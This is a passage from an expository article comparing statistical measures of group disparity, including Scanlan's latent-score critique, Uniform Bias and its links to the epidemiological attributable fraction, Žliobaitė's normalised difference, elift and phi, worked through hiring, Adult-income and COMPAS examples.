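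Scanlan instead calculates d from the two rates, as above. For mammograms, d hardly changes, going from 0.19 to 0.21. It changes more in a study of fifth-graders before and after schools began to require hepatitis B vaccination. The vaccination rate rose from 8 to 46 percent among white children and from 3 to 33 percent among Black children. The ratio of the two vaccination rates moved much closer to 1, but the ratio of the unvaccinated rates moved further from 1, and the mean difference grew from 5 to 13 percentage points. Meanwhile, d fell from 0.47 to 0.34, as one would expect from a requirement that applies to everybody.

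Scanlan also imagines four employers, A to D, that hire 20, 40, 70 and 80 percent of an advantaged group. All four have a score gap of 0.5. The ratio of hiring rates ranks them A, B, C, D from most to least unequal, and the ratio of rejection rates gives the reverse order. The mean difference ranks them C, B, D, A, and the odds ratio reverses that order. Scanlan considers it absurd to call an employer more biased in hiring and less biased in rejecting, and concludes that any measure that distinguishes between the four is flawed.

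This conclusion follows if bias means the size of the score gap, since Scanlan gave all four employers the same gap. But people also care about how many applicants are affected. For every 100 disadvantaged applicants, employer A hires 11 fewer than it would at the advantaged group's rate, and employer D hires about 17 fewer. A measure that gives both employers the same value doesn't reflect this difference.

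### Replies from health researchers

Some health researchers care most about how many people are affected. *Long-term trends of inequalities in mortality in 6 European countries* argues that absolute inequalities ultimately matter most, because people's lives depend on the excess death rate, "not the relative excess of a more and more infrequent event".

Absolute differences are also easier to reduce than relative ones. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 people die each year in a poorer group and 10 in 1,000 in a richer one, and the richer group's rate falls by a fifth, to 8. The absolute difference narrows if the poorer group's rate falls by more than a tenth, but the ratio narrows only if it falls by more than a fifth. *Progress against inequalities in mortality*, a study of 15 European countries from 1990 to 2015, found that many had reduced absolute inequalities, particularly among men, but almost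 none had reduced relative ones. Relative inequality can still fall, and *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* points to examples in Great Britain and the United States in response to the argument that such falls are harder to achieve while health is improving.

Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, tested Scanlan's claim with data on child mortality and health care in 43 low- and middle-income countries, comparing the poorest and richest 40 percent of each population. They confirmed that both the ratio and the difference vary with how common the outcome is. This is partly because the overall rate limits how far apart the groups can be. If 90 percent of all children are vaccinated and the population is split into two equal groups, the rates can't be further apart than 100 and 80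 percent, so the ratio can't exceed 1.25. But the ratio also varied with the overall rate where no such ceiling applied.

The ratio between rich and poor could differ greatly depending on whether it compared success rates or failure rates. In Brazil, where skilled staff attend most births, poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without them, while rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have them. Houweling and colleagues found that the two ratios' rankings of countries were negatively correlated for attendance at birth (−0.47), roughly uncorrelated for antenatal care, and positively correlated for child mortality (0.32) and immunisation (0.40).

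They also reject Scanlan's earlier claim that relative inequality almost inevitably rises as mortality falls. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had comparatively low child mortality, but ratios of only 1.15 and 1.01. This is less of a problem for the latent-score model than for that claim, because a very small score gap produces a ratio near 1 at any level of mortality. Scanlan accepts that the size of the gap also affects the ratios, and thinks departures from the usual pattern are the main thing worth studying.

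Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009), in *Variations in relative health inequalities*, measured how closely ratios follow prevalence in European data. The correlation between the prevalence of poor health and relative inequality by education was −0.22 across age groups in 23 countries. For mortality, the correlation was about −0.4 in a dataset covering ten populations, and it was similar but not statistically significant in a Norwegian dataset. The correlation for poor health was −0.67 among populations in which at least half reported it, and there was no correlation among the others. If the gap were the same in every population, the ratio would change fastest where the outcome is rare. Real populations presumably differ enough in their gaps to hide this effect where the outcome is rare, so prevalence explains only part of the variation.

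Houweling and colleagues suggest comparing populations with similar overall levels. In both Malawi and Peru, skilled staff attended about 55 percent of births, but the difference between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. They also consider the odds ratio, which has no ceiling and doesn't depend on whether one counts successes or failures. But the odds ratio is not constant in the model. Scanlan (2008), in *Approaches to measuring health disparities*, notes that it tends to change with prevalence in the opposite direction to the mean difference, as in the first table above.

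Researchers still run into this problem. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compares two indicators in 92 countries: the share of children who have had three doses of a combined vaccine and the share who have had none. Inequality between regions was greater for the three-dose indicator in absolute terms, but greater for the zero-dose indicator in relative terms. The two indicators are not exact opposites, since a child with one dose counts towards neither.

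### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes normal scores, equal spreads and a single cut-off, and real selection may violate any of these.

The scores themselves don't have to be normal. Any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the pass rates unchanged, so it is enough that some such rescaling would make both groups' scores normal with equal spread. For example, Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, found that normal distributions fit the poverty data poorly. But the implied gap between Black and white incomes is 0.52 at half the poverty line, 0.55 at the line and 0.54 at 125 percent of it, which is close to constant over that range.

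Lambert and Subramanian (2014), in *Disparities in socio-economic outcomes*, had already analysed Scanlan's pattern with the theory of stochastic ordering, which compares whole distributions. Thomas and Hettmansperger proved that the pattern holds whenever the disadvantaged group's relative numbers fall steadily as the score rises, the property used in the explanation above. Two normal distributions with equal spread have this property, as do two uniform or logistic distributions that differ only by a shift. Shifted Pareto and lognormal distributions, which have long upper tails, do not, so the pattern is not guaranteed for them.

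When the groups' spreads differ, the score gap is an even less reliable guide to differences in selection rates. In the next table, the group averages differ by half the unprotected group's standard deviation throughout, while the protected group's spread varies.

| Protected group's spread, relative to the unprotected group's | Impact ratio at 90% | Impact ratio at 50% | Impact ratio at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
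| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With the wider spread, the impact ratio stops falling as the employer becomes more selective, and rises back to 0.93 at a 1 percent selection rate. A group with a lower average but more varied scores has relatively many people at the very top. In an example from Thomas and Hettmansperger, the averages differ by only 0.1 and the disadvantaged group's spread is 10 percent wider, so an employer that selects fewer than about 16 percent of the advantaged group will select the disadvantaged group at a higher rate.

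College admission tests fit the model fairly well. Thomas and Hettmansperger use SAT reading scores, which averaged 429 among African American students and 531 among white students, with standard deviations of 103 and 100, so the gap is about one standard deviation. A minimum score of 400 would give an impact ratio of 0.68, and a minimum of 600 would give 0.20. But students tend to apply to colleges that they expect to admit them, so the applicants to any one college may have quite different score distributions.

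Outside testing, a single cut-off is the hardest assumption to defend. When the US Department of Justice sued Ferguson, Missouri, over its arrest warrants and citations, Scanlan argued that issuing fewer of them would tend to increase the proportion that went to African Americans. Thomas and Hettmansperger reply that this case has no measured score and no evidence about how one would be distributed, and that it is unrealistic to expect many police officers to act like an admissions office with one minimum score. They raise similar doubts about school discipline.

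Hiring also often involves more than one cut-off. Suppose an employer uses two tests whose scores are unrelated within each group. Each test has a gap of 0.5 and a cut-off that half of the unprotected group pass. Then 25 percent of the unprotected group and 9.5 percent of the protected group pass both tests. Calculating d from these final rates gives 0.63, although the gap on each test is 0.5.

Pooling several jobs can produce an apparent score gap even when there is none within each job. In the earlier hiring example with two jobs, the overall rates imply a score gap of 0.25, but the rates within each job imply a gap of zero.

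## Uniform Bias: the shortfall against the overall rate

Uniform Bias needs no assumptions about scores or cut-offs. It compares the real table with an imaginary one in which both groups have the same favourable rate. The two tables have the same number of people n, protected share P and number of favourable outcomes n·f, and can differ only in how those outcomes are split between the groups.

At parity, both groups have the overall rate f. Uniform Bias is the protected group's shortfall divided by the n·P·f favourable outcomes that it would then have:

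Uniform Bias = (n·P·f − n·P·f_p) / (n·P·f) = 1 − f_p / f

The company in the hiring example would have hired 50 women at parity but hired 40, so its Uniform Bias is 0.2. A value of 0 means parity, 1 means the protected group gets no favourable outcomes, and a negative value means it gets more than it would at parity.

In the Adult data, 7,841 of the 32,561 people, or 24.1 percent, earn more than $50,000. At that rate, 2,594 of the 10,771 women would be high earners. Only 1,179 are, which is 45 percent of 2,594, so Uniform Bias is 0.55. In a summary for general readers, Scarone and colleagues explain that the women's rate, 11 percent, is about 55 percent less than 24 percent. To reach 2,594, the women would need 120 percent more high earners than they have. The earlier version of the paper gives 122 percent, which doesn't match its own counts. This target assumes that the total number of high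 earners stays fixed, so the number of high-earning men would have to fall from 6,662 to 5,247. If the total could change, parity could be reached with other numbers of high-earning women and men.

Scarone and colleagues also describe the measure as a procedure. It starts with the table at parity and takes a fraction b of the protected people who have the favourable outcome. Each of them swaps outcomes with an unprotected person who doesn't have it, and the new table has a Uniform Bias of b. For Adult, the table at parity has 2,594 high-earning women, and 1,415 of them swap outcomes with low-earning men. The swaps are only a way to interpret the number, not a theory of how the gap arose.

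### Links to the older measures

The gap between f and f_p is U·(f_u − f_p), as in the formula for the shortfall. Dividing it by f gives

Uniform Bias = U × mean difference / f

To use the impact ratio r instead, solve the earlier formula that links it to Uniform Bias:

Uniform Bias = U·(1 − r) / (U + P·r)

For the hiring example, this is 0.75 × 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75), which is again 0.2.

Because the impact ratio and P together determine Uniform Bias, any threshold for Uniform Bias implies a threshold for the impact ratio that varies with group size. The 10 percent standard requires an impact ratio of at least 0.89 when the protected group is a tenth of the population, 0.82 when it is half, and only 0.47 when it is nine tenths. The standard is therefore stricter than the four-fifths rule for small protected groups and much more lenient for large ones.

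### Different datasets with the same Uniform Bias

Uniform Bias has the same problem that Scarone and colleagues, who proposed it, find in the older measures. They reproduce a table of example rates from a 2016 chapter on adverse impact by Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw. Two rows have the same Uniform Bias, and the protected group is a tenth of the population in both.

| Protected rate | Unprotected rate | Mean difference | Odds ratio | Impact ratio | Uniform Bias |
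|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 41% | 51% | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The rates of 41 and 51 percent are exactly five times those of 8.2 and 10.2 percent. Multiplying both rates by the same number never changes Uniform Bias, so it is the same for both datasets, even though their mean differences and odds ratios differ.

For groups of these sizes, Uniform Bias and the impact ratio are functions of each other. Scarone and colleagues present the row with 8.2 and 10.2 percent as a case where Uniform Bias detects an adverse impact that the impact ratio misses. The verdicts differ only because a Uniform Bias of 10 percent corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.89, while the four-fifths rule uses a threshold of 0.8.

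Like the constructed tables, the following datasets share two fixed rates, but these are f_p and f instead of f_p and f_u. In each dataset, 250 of 1,000 people get the favourable outcome, including 20 percent of the protected group.

| Protected people | With favourable outcome | Unprotected people | With favourable outcome | Impact ratio | Mean difference | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
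| 100 | 20 | 900 | 230 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 180 | 100 | 70 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Across the three datasets, the unprotected group's rate rises from 26 percent to 70 percent, while Uniform Bias stays at 0.20. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, objects that the impact ratio and the mean difference can give identical values for datasets with "substantially different label distributions". These three datasets also fit that description, yet they have the same Uniform Bias. Some different datasets will inevitably share a value, because a table has three independent proportions and no simple formula of this kind can record all three in one number.

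### An older formula from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used the same formula since the 1950s. Their population attributable fraction estimates how much of a disease is due to a risk factor such as smoking. *Improving the estimation of the burden of risk factors* credits the idea to Levin in 1953 and writes it as

attributable fraction = (rate in everyone − rate in the unexposed) / rate in everyone

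Let the "disease" be the favourable outcome and the "exposure" be membership of the unprotected group. The unexposed people are then the protected group, and the fraction becomes (f − f_p) / f, which is Uniform Bias.

Levin's formula is better known in another form, which *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains. With p for the exposed share of the population and RR for the relative risk (the exposed group's rate divided by the unexposed group's),

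attributable fraction = p·(RR − 1) / (1 + p·(RR − 1))

Setting p = U and RR = 1/r turns this into the formula above that links Uniform Bias to the impact ratio. A further version, by Miettinen, appears in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*. It multiplies the exposed group's share of all cases by (RR − 1)/RR, so

Uniform Bias = (unprotected group's share of favourable outcomes) × (1 − r)

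In the hiring example, men have 160 of the 200 jobs, and 0.8 × 0.25 is 0.2.

Scarone and colleagues don't cite this literature, and they call Uniform Bias the first interpretable measure that an analyst can compute directly from a dataset. Their version is at least easier to read than Levin's. *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease* suggests that one reason people understand the attributable fraction poorly may be that the meaning of Levin's formula isn't obvious.

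The same fraction can describe different counts. An epidemiologist would calculate how many of the 7,841 high incomes in Adult would remain if everyone had the women's rate. Only 3,564 would, a reduction of 4,277, or 55 percent. Scarone and colleagues instead count how many high-earning women are missing relative to the 2,594 expected at parity. The shortfall is 1,415, which is also 55 percent.

The comparison also helps answer whether a disparity measure should depend on group size. Epidemiologists want the attributable fraction to reflect both the strength of a risk factor and how common it is, because a rare risk factor causes less disease in the population than an equally strong, common one. If exposure becomes rarer while the relative risk stays the same, the attributable fraction falls, as Uniform Bias does in the constructed tables when the unprotected group shrinks. Epidemiologists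 would not call the relative risk defective for staying the same, because it measures only the strength of the association.

For the attributable fraction, epidemiologists also require that the exposure cause the disease. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that Levin's formula is guaranteed to be valid only without confounding, that is, when no third factor distorts the comparison between exposed and unexposed people. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, study the error that confounding introduces and how to correct it. In the two-job version of the hiring example, the choice of job is a confounder. Men and women have equal hiring rates within each job, so the adjusted relative risk is 1. With this adjusted risk, Miettinen's version of the formula gives 0.8 × 0 = 0, while Uniform Bias is still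 0.2.

### The possible range

Across all datasets, Uniform Bias can take any value from minus infinity to 1, but group sizes and the overall rate limit it in any particular one. The earlier version of the paper by Scarone and colleagues gives exact bounds, which simplify to

highest value = the smaller of 1 and U·(1 − f) / (P·f)

lowest value = 1 − 1 / (the larger of P and f)

The highest value is 1 if there are enough unprotected people to take all the favourable outcomes. Otherwise some must go to the protected group, and the highest value is below 1. The value is lowest when the protected group takes every favourable outcome or all its members have one. The hiring company could have hired all 150 women, which would have given a Uniform Bias of −2, so the range in that example is −2 to 1. A value of 0.2 is therefore a fifth of the way from 0 to the worst possible result for women, while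 −0.2 is a tenth of the way from 0 to the best.

When the protected group is large, the upper bound can be so low that no distribution of the outcomes could disadvantage the group enough to violate the 10 percent standard. The constructed dataset has 995 protected and 5 unprotected people, 203 of whom get the favourable outcome. Even if all five unprotected people had got it, the protected group would still have had 198, and Uniform Bias would have been 2.0 percent. The actual value of 1.5 percent is small, but it is three quarters of that maximum.

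The problem also occurs at less extreme group sizes. When half of all people get the favourable outcome, Uniform Bias can never exceed 10 percent for a protected group that makes up more than about 91 percent of the population. At 91 percent, the dataset would just meet the standard even if everyone outside the group got the favourable outcome and only 45 percent of those inside it did.

### Favourable and unfavourable outcomes

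Uniform Bias also changes when one counts the bad outcome instead of the good one:

Uniform Bias for the unfavourable outcome = −(Uniform Bias) × f / (1 − f)

The hiring company rejected 110 women, and it would have rejected 100 at parity. The women therefore have 20 percent too few hires but only 10 percent too many rejections. The same 10 people account for both figures, but at parity the company would have rejected twice as many women as it hired.

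Scarone and colleagues define the measure for either group and either outcome, so Adult has four values:

| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Men | −0.27 | 0.09 |

With only two groups and two outcomes, all four measures are zero if any one of them is. When they aren't zero, their sizes can differ a lot. Three of these values violate the 10 percent standard and one meets it, although all four measure the same inequality.

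Two datasets with the same Uniform Bias for the favourable outcome can have different values for the unfavourable one. When the favourable rates are 8.2 and 10.2 percent, the protected group has 2 percent too many unfavourable outcomes, compared with 18 percent too many when the rates are 41 and 51 percent.

The direction matters because many datasets label a bad outcome as "positive". The earlier version of the paper treats the positive label as favourable throughout, but in six of its nine datasets it marks an unwanted outcome. These outcomes are the altered diagnosis in Fertility, kidney disease, diabetes, a classification as autistic, a missed loan payment, and a medium or high risk score. The following values come from the counts in the paper.

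| Dataset | Protected group | "Positive" outcome | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women | Income above $50,000 | 0.55 |
| Default | Women | Default on a credit card payment | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | Older people | Diabetes | −0.07 |
| Autism | Women | Classified as autistic | −0.14 |
| COMPAS | African Americans | Medium or high risk score | −0.34 |

The value for Default looks like a slight disadvantage for women, but it means that they default 6 percent less often than everyone together. The value for COMPAS looks like a large advantage for African Americans. In fact they get medium or high risk scores 34 percent more often than the whole population. (In the Abalone dataset, the "protected group" consists of female shellfish, so neither sign has a moral meaning.)

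The paper gives −0.27 for COMPAS, but neither this nor its other negative values follow from the definition. They match the unprotected group's shortfall with a minus sign in front. For COMPAS, people who aren't African American have 27 percent fewer medium or high scores than they would at parity. Comparing these values with others requires recalculating them from the counts.

### Targets other than parity

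Equal rates are not always the right target. Scarone and colleagues give the example of a university entrance test with a strong focus on mathematics, on which arts students would be expected to do worse than science students. The earlier version of the paper therefore includes a constant C, the ratio of f_p to f that the analyst considers unbiased:

Uniform Bias = 1 − f_p / (C·f)

With C = 1, this is the ordinary measure. For the arts students, they suggest C might be 1/4, based on past success rates.

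The choice of C can decide the result. In the hiring example, f_p / f is 0.8, so an analyst who sets C to 0.8 finds no bias. Past success rates are a risky source for C, because any discrimination that lowered them would also lower the target. The measure does not specify C, so the analyst has to choose it by judging the case.

The later version of the paper replaces C with a separate constant for each group and outcome. Analysts can't choose these constants freely, because each group's target rates for all outcomes have to add up to 1. If a group's target rate for high risk scores goes down, its target rate for some other score has to go up.

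### More than two groups or outcomes

A ratio between two groups is harder to apply when there are several, because someone has to decide which ones to compare. Uniform Bias compares each group with the whole population, so Scarone and colleagues can extend it to several groups by repeating the same calculation. For any group and outcome, Uniform Bias is 1 minus the ratio of the group's rate of that outcome to the overall rate.

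They apply this to 60,798 COMPAS records, which have three risk levels. Overall, 68.2 percent of the scores are low, 20.5 percent medium and 11.2 percent high. For high scores, the values are:

| | Non-white | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.290 | 0.306 | −0.085 |
| Women | 0.249 | 0.384 | 0.304 |
| All | −0.181 | 0.325 | 0 |

A high score is bad for the person who gets it, so a negative value here means a disadvantage. Non-white men get high scores 29 percent more often than the population as a whole. An analyst looking only at sex would find an excess of 8.5 percent for men, and one looking only at race would find an excess of 18.1 percent for non-white people.

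In the row for both sexes, white people's advantage looks nearly twice as large as non-white people's disadvantage because the groups differ in size. Non-white people make up 64 percent of the records, so the overall rate is closer to their rate of 13.3 percent than to white people's 7.6 percent. The gap between those two rates is the same whichever group is compared with the other.

The result for non-white men also depends on the risk level. Their values are −0.290 for high scores, −0.117 for medium scores and 0.083 for low scores. Only the value for low scores meets the 10 percent standard, because low scores are so common that even a large number of missing ones is a small percentage. The four combinations of sex and race and the four broader groups each have a value at three risk levels. That makes 24 values, and the paper has no rule for combining them into one verdict.

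In a later version of the Adult data with 48,842 people, Scarone reports a value of 0.70 for high incomes among non-white women, meaning that 70 percent fewer of them have high incomes than at parity. Intersectionality research holds that the discrimination that Black women face, for example, can be more than the sum of racism and sexism. Scarone acknowledges that Uniform Bias can't yet measure how much of a combined group's value goes beyond the separate effects. For non-white men in COMPAS, multiplying the two separate ratios to the overall rate (1.085 × 1.181) gives 1.28, close to the actual 1.29. For white women, the same calculation gives a rate of high scores that is 47 percent of the overall rate, while the actual figure is 62 percent.

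### Adding records to remove the bias

Scarone and colleagues designed the measure partly to help repair data before someone trains a machine-learning model on it. They repair the data by finding more real people to include, because they don't want to change anyone's recorded income or sex.

The women in Adult are 1,415 high earners short, but that figure assumes the total number of high earners is fixed, so men lose as many as women gain. If an analyst instead adds records of high-earning women, each one raises the overall rate, and parity takes 3,045 of them. Scarone and colleagues imagine a bank that can find at most 3,000 such women and 4,500 low-earning men. Adding all 4,500 men lowers the men's rate, so 2,077 women are enough.

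Both of these options change the share of high incomes in the data, which may be a problem for a model that has to estimate how common they are. The general method keeps that share the same by giving every group the original population's mix of outcomes. In each group, it leaves the count of the most overrepresented outcome unchanged and adds people with the other outcomes until the mix matches.

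For non-white men in COMPAS, the most overrepresented outcome is a high score. The method keeps the 4,510 men with high scores and adds 7,933 records with low scores and 1,111 with medium scores. The other three combinations of sex and race have too many low scores, so it adds records with medium and high scores, including 733 for white men with high scores. In total, the method adds 11,621 records, which brings each group's share of each risk level within about 0.02 percentage points of the overall share.

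The small error comes from rounding to whole people. The method would need 182,394 new records to avoid it. The counts for the three risk levels have no common divisor, so the proportions can match exactly only if each of the four groups is as large as the whole original dataset.

Keeping the original share of high incomes can require a lot of data. For Adult, the formula requires 1,863 high-earning women and 5,875 low-earning men. The imaginary bank has access to only 4,500 low-earning men, so it could reach parity only by changing that share.

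Scarone and colleagues tested how the new data affect accuracy, using six types of model on Adult, Default and COMPAS. They randomly split each dataset into a starting sample and a remainder, which served as the outside source of new records. They then drew a sample of the original size from the repaired data so that the models wouldn't benefit simply from having more records. They report that on Adult, the repaired data that kept the original mix gave significantly higher accuracy, slightly higher precision and slightly lower recall. Results changed little on Default, and on COMPAS the repaired data gave better results on every measure.

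These results suggest that the method does little harm, but they are weaker evidence that it improves predictions. The models appear to have been tested on a fifth of their own sample, so those trained on repaired data were also tested on repaired data, which may have been easier to predict. For COMPAS, the models predicted the tool's risk level rather than whether anyone reoffended. The paper leaves the effect on accuracy within each group to future work, so it doesn't establish that the models treated the groups more equally.

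A newer version of the method can also delete records. In the larger Adult dataset, Scarone requires every combination of group and income level to be within 5 percent of parity. Without deletion, this takes 4,201 new records. Deleting the records of 1,059 high-earning men reduces that number to 1,599, because it lowers the overall rate that the other groups have to reach.

Deletion needs limits, however, because Uniform Bias doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. When Scarone let the program minimise the number of remaining records, it could cut the 30,000 records in Default to as few as 24. Those records met the fairness target, but the accuracy of models trained on them fell sharply. The newer method therefore lets analysts set a minimum number of records for each combination of group and outcome.

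## The normalised difference and other alternatives

In the constructed dataset with 995 protected and 5 unprotected people, Uniform Bias could not have exceeded 2 percent, no matter who received the 203 favourable outcomes. The normalised difference, which Žliobaitė proposed in 2015, corrects for such limits. It divides the actual gap between two groups by the largest gap possible with the same group sizes and number of favourable outcomes.

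The gap is largest when everyone in the unprotected group comes first. Žliobaitė compares this to a (supposedly fictional) evacuation of the Titanic, in which all the first-class passengers queue ahead of the third-class passengers until the boats are full. If there are too few favourable outcomes for the whole unprotected group (f below U), that group takes them all. Its rate is then f/U and the protected group's rate is 0, so the gap is f/U. If there are more than enough, every unprotected person gets one and the protected group shares the rest. Its rate is (f − U)/P, and the gap is 1 − (f − U)/P, which simplifies to (1 − f)/P. The smaller of the two expressions is always the one that applies, so

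normalised difference = (f_u − f_p) / min(f/U, (1 − f)/P)

The hiring company had 200 jobs and 450 male applicants. If it had filled every job with a man, it would have hired 44.4 percent of the men, and the gap between men and women would have been 44.4 percentage points. The actual gap of 8.9 points is a fifth of that, so the normalised difference is 0.2. Counting people gives the same result, because women are 10 hires short of parity and the largest possible shortfall is 50.

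The normalised difference can be 1 even when some members of the protected group get a favourable decision. If a company had 500 jobs and hired men first, it would hire all 450 men and 50 of the 150 women. The normalised difference would be 1 because the company couldn't fill the jobs with fewer women.

### The Adult experiment

Žliobaitė introduced the normalised difference to compare classifiers that accept different numbers of people. For the first test, Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression on half of the Adult data to predict high income without using sex as an input, and evaluated it on the other half. Accepting someone meant labelling them a high earner. As the threshold moved, the mean difference shrank to zero at the two ends of the range, where the model accepted everybody or nobody, but the normalised difference was flat over a large part of the range and close to its value in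 the data. Žliobaitė also reports that the normalised difference correctly shows no discrimination at the two ends, although its formula divides zero by zero there.

In the second test, Žliobaitė trained three types of classifier in three ways: with sex as an input, without it, and without it on "massaged" data. Massaging relabels some low-ranked men from high to low income, and an equal number of high-ranked women from low to high, until the training data have no gap. The test data keep their original labels. Figures below are percentages or percentage points.

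| | Share accepted | Accuracy | Mean difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.7 | – | 19.9 | 54.4 |
| Logistic regression with sex | 20.2 | 84.9 | 18.3 | 61.4 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 20.1 | 84.9 | 17.6 | 59.6 |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1 | 83.5 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes with sex | 15.4 | 81.9 | 13.5 | 59.7 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 14.4 | 81.4 | 10.9 | 51.3 |
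| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4 | 81.5 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Decision tree with sex | 19.6 | 85.1 | 17.9 | 61.9 |
| Decision tree without sex | 19.6 | 85.0 | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| Decision tree, massaged | 22.9 | 83.5 | 6.1 | 18.1 |

Naive Bayes without sex as an input has a mean difference of 10.9 points, little more than half the 19.9 points in the data. But it also accepts far fewer people, which reduces the largest possible gap from about 37 points to 21, so the normalised difference falls only from 54.4 to 51.3. Logistic regression with sex lowers the mean difference slightly but raises the normalised difference to 61.4. Žliobaitė concludes that a classifier trained on discriminatory data without any safeguard amplifies the discrimination. By the normalised difference, this is true of five of the six classifiers trained on unmodified labels, all except naive Bayes without sex.

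The two measures also give different results for massaging. The massaged versions of logistic regression and naive Bayes have almost the same mean difference, but their normalised differences are 21.3 and 29.7.

These results are good evidence against comparing classifiers by the mean difference, but not against using the impact ratio. The impact ratio, calculated from the table, is about 0.36 in the data, 0.30 for logistic regression with sex and 0.39 for naive Bayes without it, the same order as under the normalised difference. The score gap implied by the two rates also gives this order, but it makes the improvement from naive Bayes look larger because the gap falls by nearly a quarter, from 0.72 to about 0.55.

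The same pattern appears in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which reports the impact ratio and the mean difference for a screening system built on the Adult data. The system advances 12.8 percent of people, with an impact ratio by sex of 0.078. If women make up a third of the test set, as they do in the full data, the system advances about 18.5 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. The mean difference is then 17 points, smaller than in the data, but the normalised difference is 0.89.

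Žliobaitė also calculated how much accuracy a classifier that knew everyone's true income would lose at parity. To accept 24.7 percent of both men and women, it would have to reject some high-earning men and accept the same number of low-earning women. Each swap produces two errors, so it would be wrong about nearly 9 percent of people. Žliobaitė measures accuracy relative to random guessing with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a random one. If the overall share accepted stays fixed, this classifier's kappa falls linearly as the normalised difference is reduced, from 1 to about 0.77 at parity. This is a loss of accuracy only if the recorded labels are correct, which Žliobaitė assumes.

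### The link to Uniform Bias

Uniform Bias equals U·(f_u − f_p)/f. When there are no more favourable outcomes than unprotected people (f ≤ U), the largest possible gap is f/U. Dividing the mean difference by this gap gives the same expression, so the normalised difference and Uniform Bias are identical. Adult meets this condition, with f = 0.24 and U = 0.67. Scarone and colleagues calculate a Uniform Bias of 0.545 for the full dataset, and Žliobaitė's normalised difference for the test half is 0.544. All the classifiers in the table also meet the condition, so the table's last column also shows their Uniform Bias.

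When f is larger than U, the largest possible gap is (1 − f)/P, and

normalised difference = P·(f_u − f_p) / (1 − f)

In this case the highest possible Uniform Bias is U·(1 − f)/(P·f). Dividing Uniform Bias by this cancels U and f:

[U·(f_u − f_p)/f] × [P·f / (U·(1 − f))] = P·(f_u − f_p) / (1 − f)

The normalised difference is then Uniform Bias divided by its maximum. When f is at most U, that maximum is 1, so the same rule covers both cases.

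*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) lists the normalised difference and gives a small example of the second case. A model flags 12 of the 16 people in one group and 2 of the 8 in another as bad risks. Avoiding the flag is the favourable outcome, which 4 people in the larger group and 6 in the smaller group receive. At the overall rate of 10 in 24, the larger group would have 6.67 favourable outcomes, so its Uniform Bias is 0.40. The smaller group has only 8 people, so even if all of them had avoided the flag, 2 of the 10 favourable outcomes would still have gone to the larger group, for a Uniform Bias of 0.70. The normalised difference is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57.

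The two measures are also equal when they are negative, because Žliobaitė's formula divides by the same maximum whichever group is ahead. If the company had hired all 150 women and only 50 men, both measures would be −2. Žliobaitė's survey gives −1 as the limit for reverse discrimination, which is incorrect for groups this unequal.

Geneticists use a version without this problem, called D′, to measure how strongly the variants at two places in a genome occur together. The formula in *Population genomics of intrapatient HIV-1 evolution* divides the association by the largest value it could have given how common each variant is, with separate maximums for positive and negative associations. In the hiring example, D′ would be −1 if the company hired every woman. If it hired 60 women, 10 more than at parity, D′ would be −0.1, while the normalised difference and Uniform Bias would be −0.2.

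### Elift, phi and mutual information

Uniform Bias compares the protected group with everybody. Elift, as Scarone and colleagues define it, does the same for the unprotected group:

elift = f_u / f

A value of 1 means parity, and a higher value means the unprotected group is ahead. In the hiring example, elift is 16/15, or about 1.07.

Other authors define elift differently. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), a thesis that credits its measures to Pedreschi and colleagues, defines it as the protected group's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate, which gives 1.10 for the hiring example. Žliobaitė's survey gives the formula f_u/f but lists 0 as the value for maximum discrimination, which would be right for f_p/f.

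The thesis uses the name elift_c for f_p/f. Uniform Bias is 1 minus elift_c, so data-mining researchers were already using the same comparison about a decade before Scarone and colleagues presented theirs as new. The thesis also warns that the choice of measure critically affects which cases of possible discrimination rank highest. Citing Pedreschi and colleagues, it reports that the largest differences are between the impact ratio and the ratio of refusal rates.

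The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between group membership and outcome, with each coded as 0 or 1. In the notation used here,

phi = (f_u − f_p) × √[P·U / (f·(1 − f))]

Phi is 0 at parity and 0.08 in the hiring example. It equals the z statistic divided by √n, so it doesn't depend on the total number of people, but it still depends on the relative sizes of the groups. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* describes phi as a poorly behaved measure of effect size, partly because it mixes the association with the row and column totals.

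As a result, phi usually can't reach 1. *Windfalls and pitfalls*, which discusses the square of phi in genetics, lists as its first pitfall that the maximum depends on how common the two variants are. If the hiring company had given all 200 jobs to men, phi would have been only 0.41. The actual value of 0.08 is a fifth of this maximum, so dividing phi by its maximum gives the normalised difference again.

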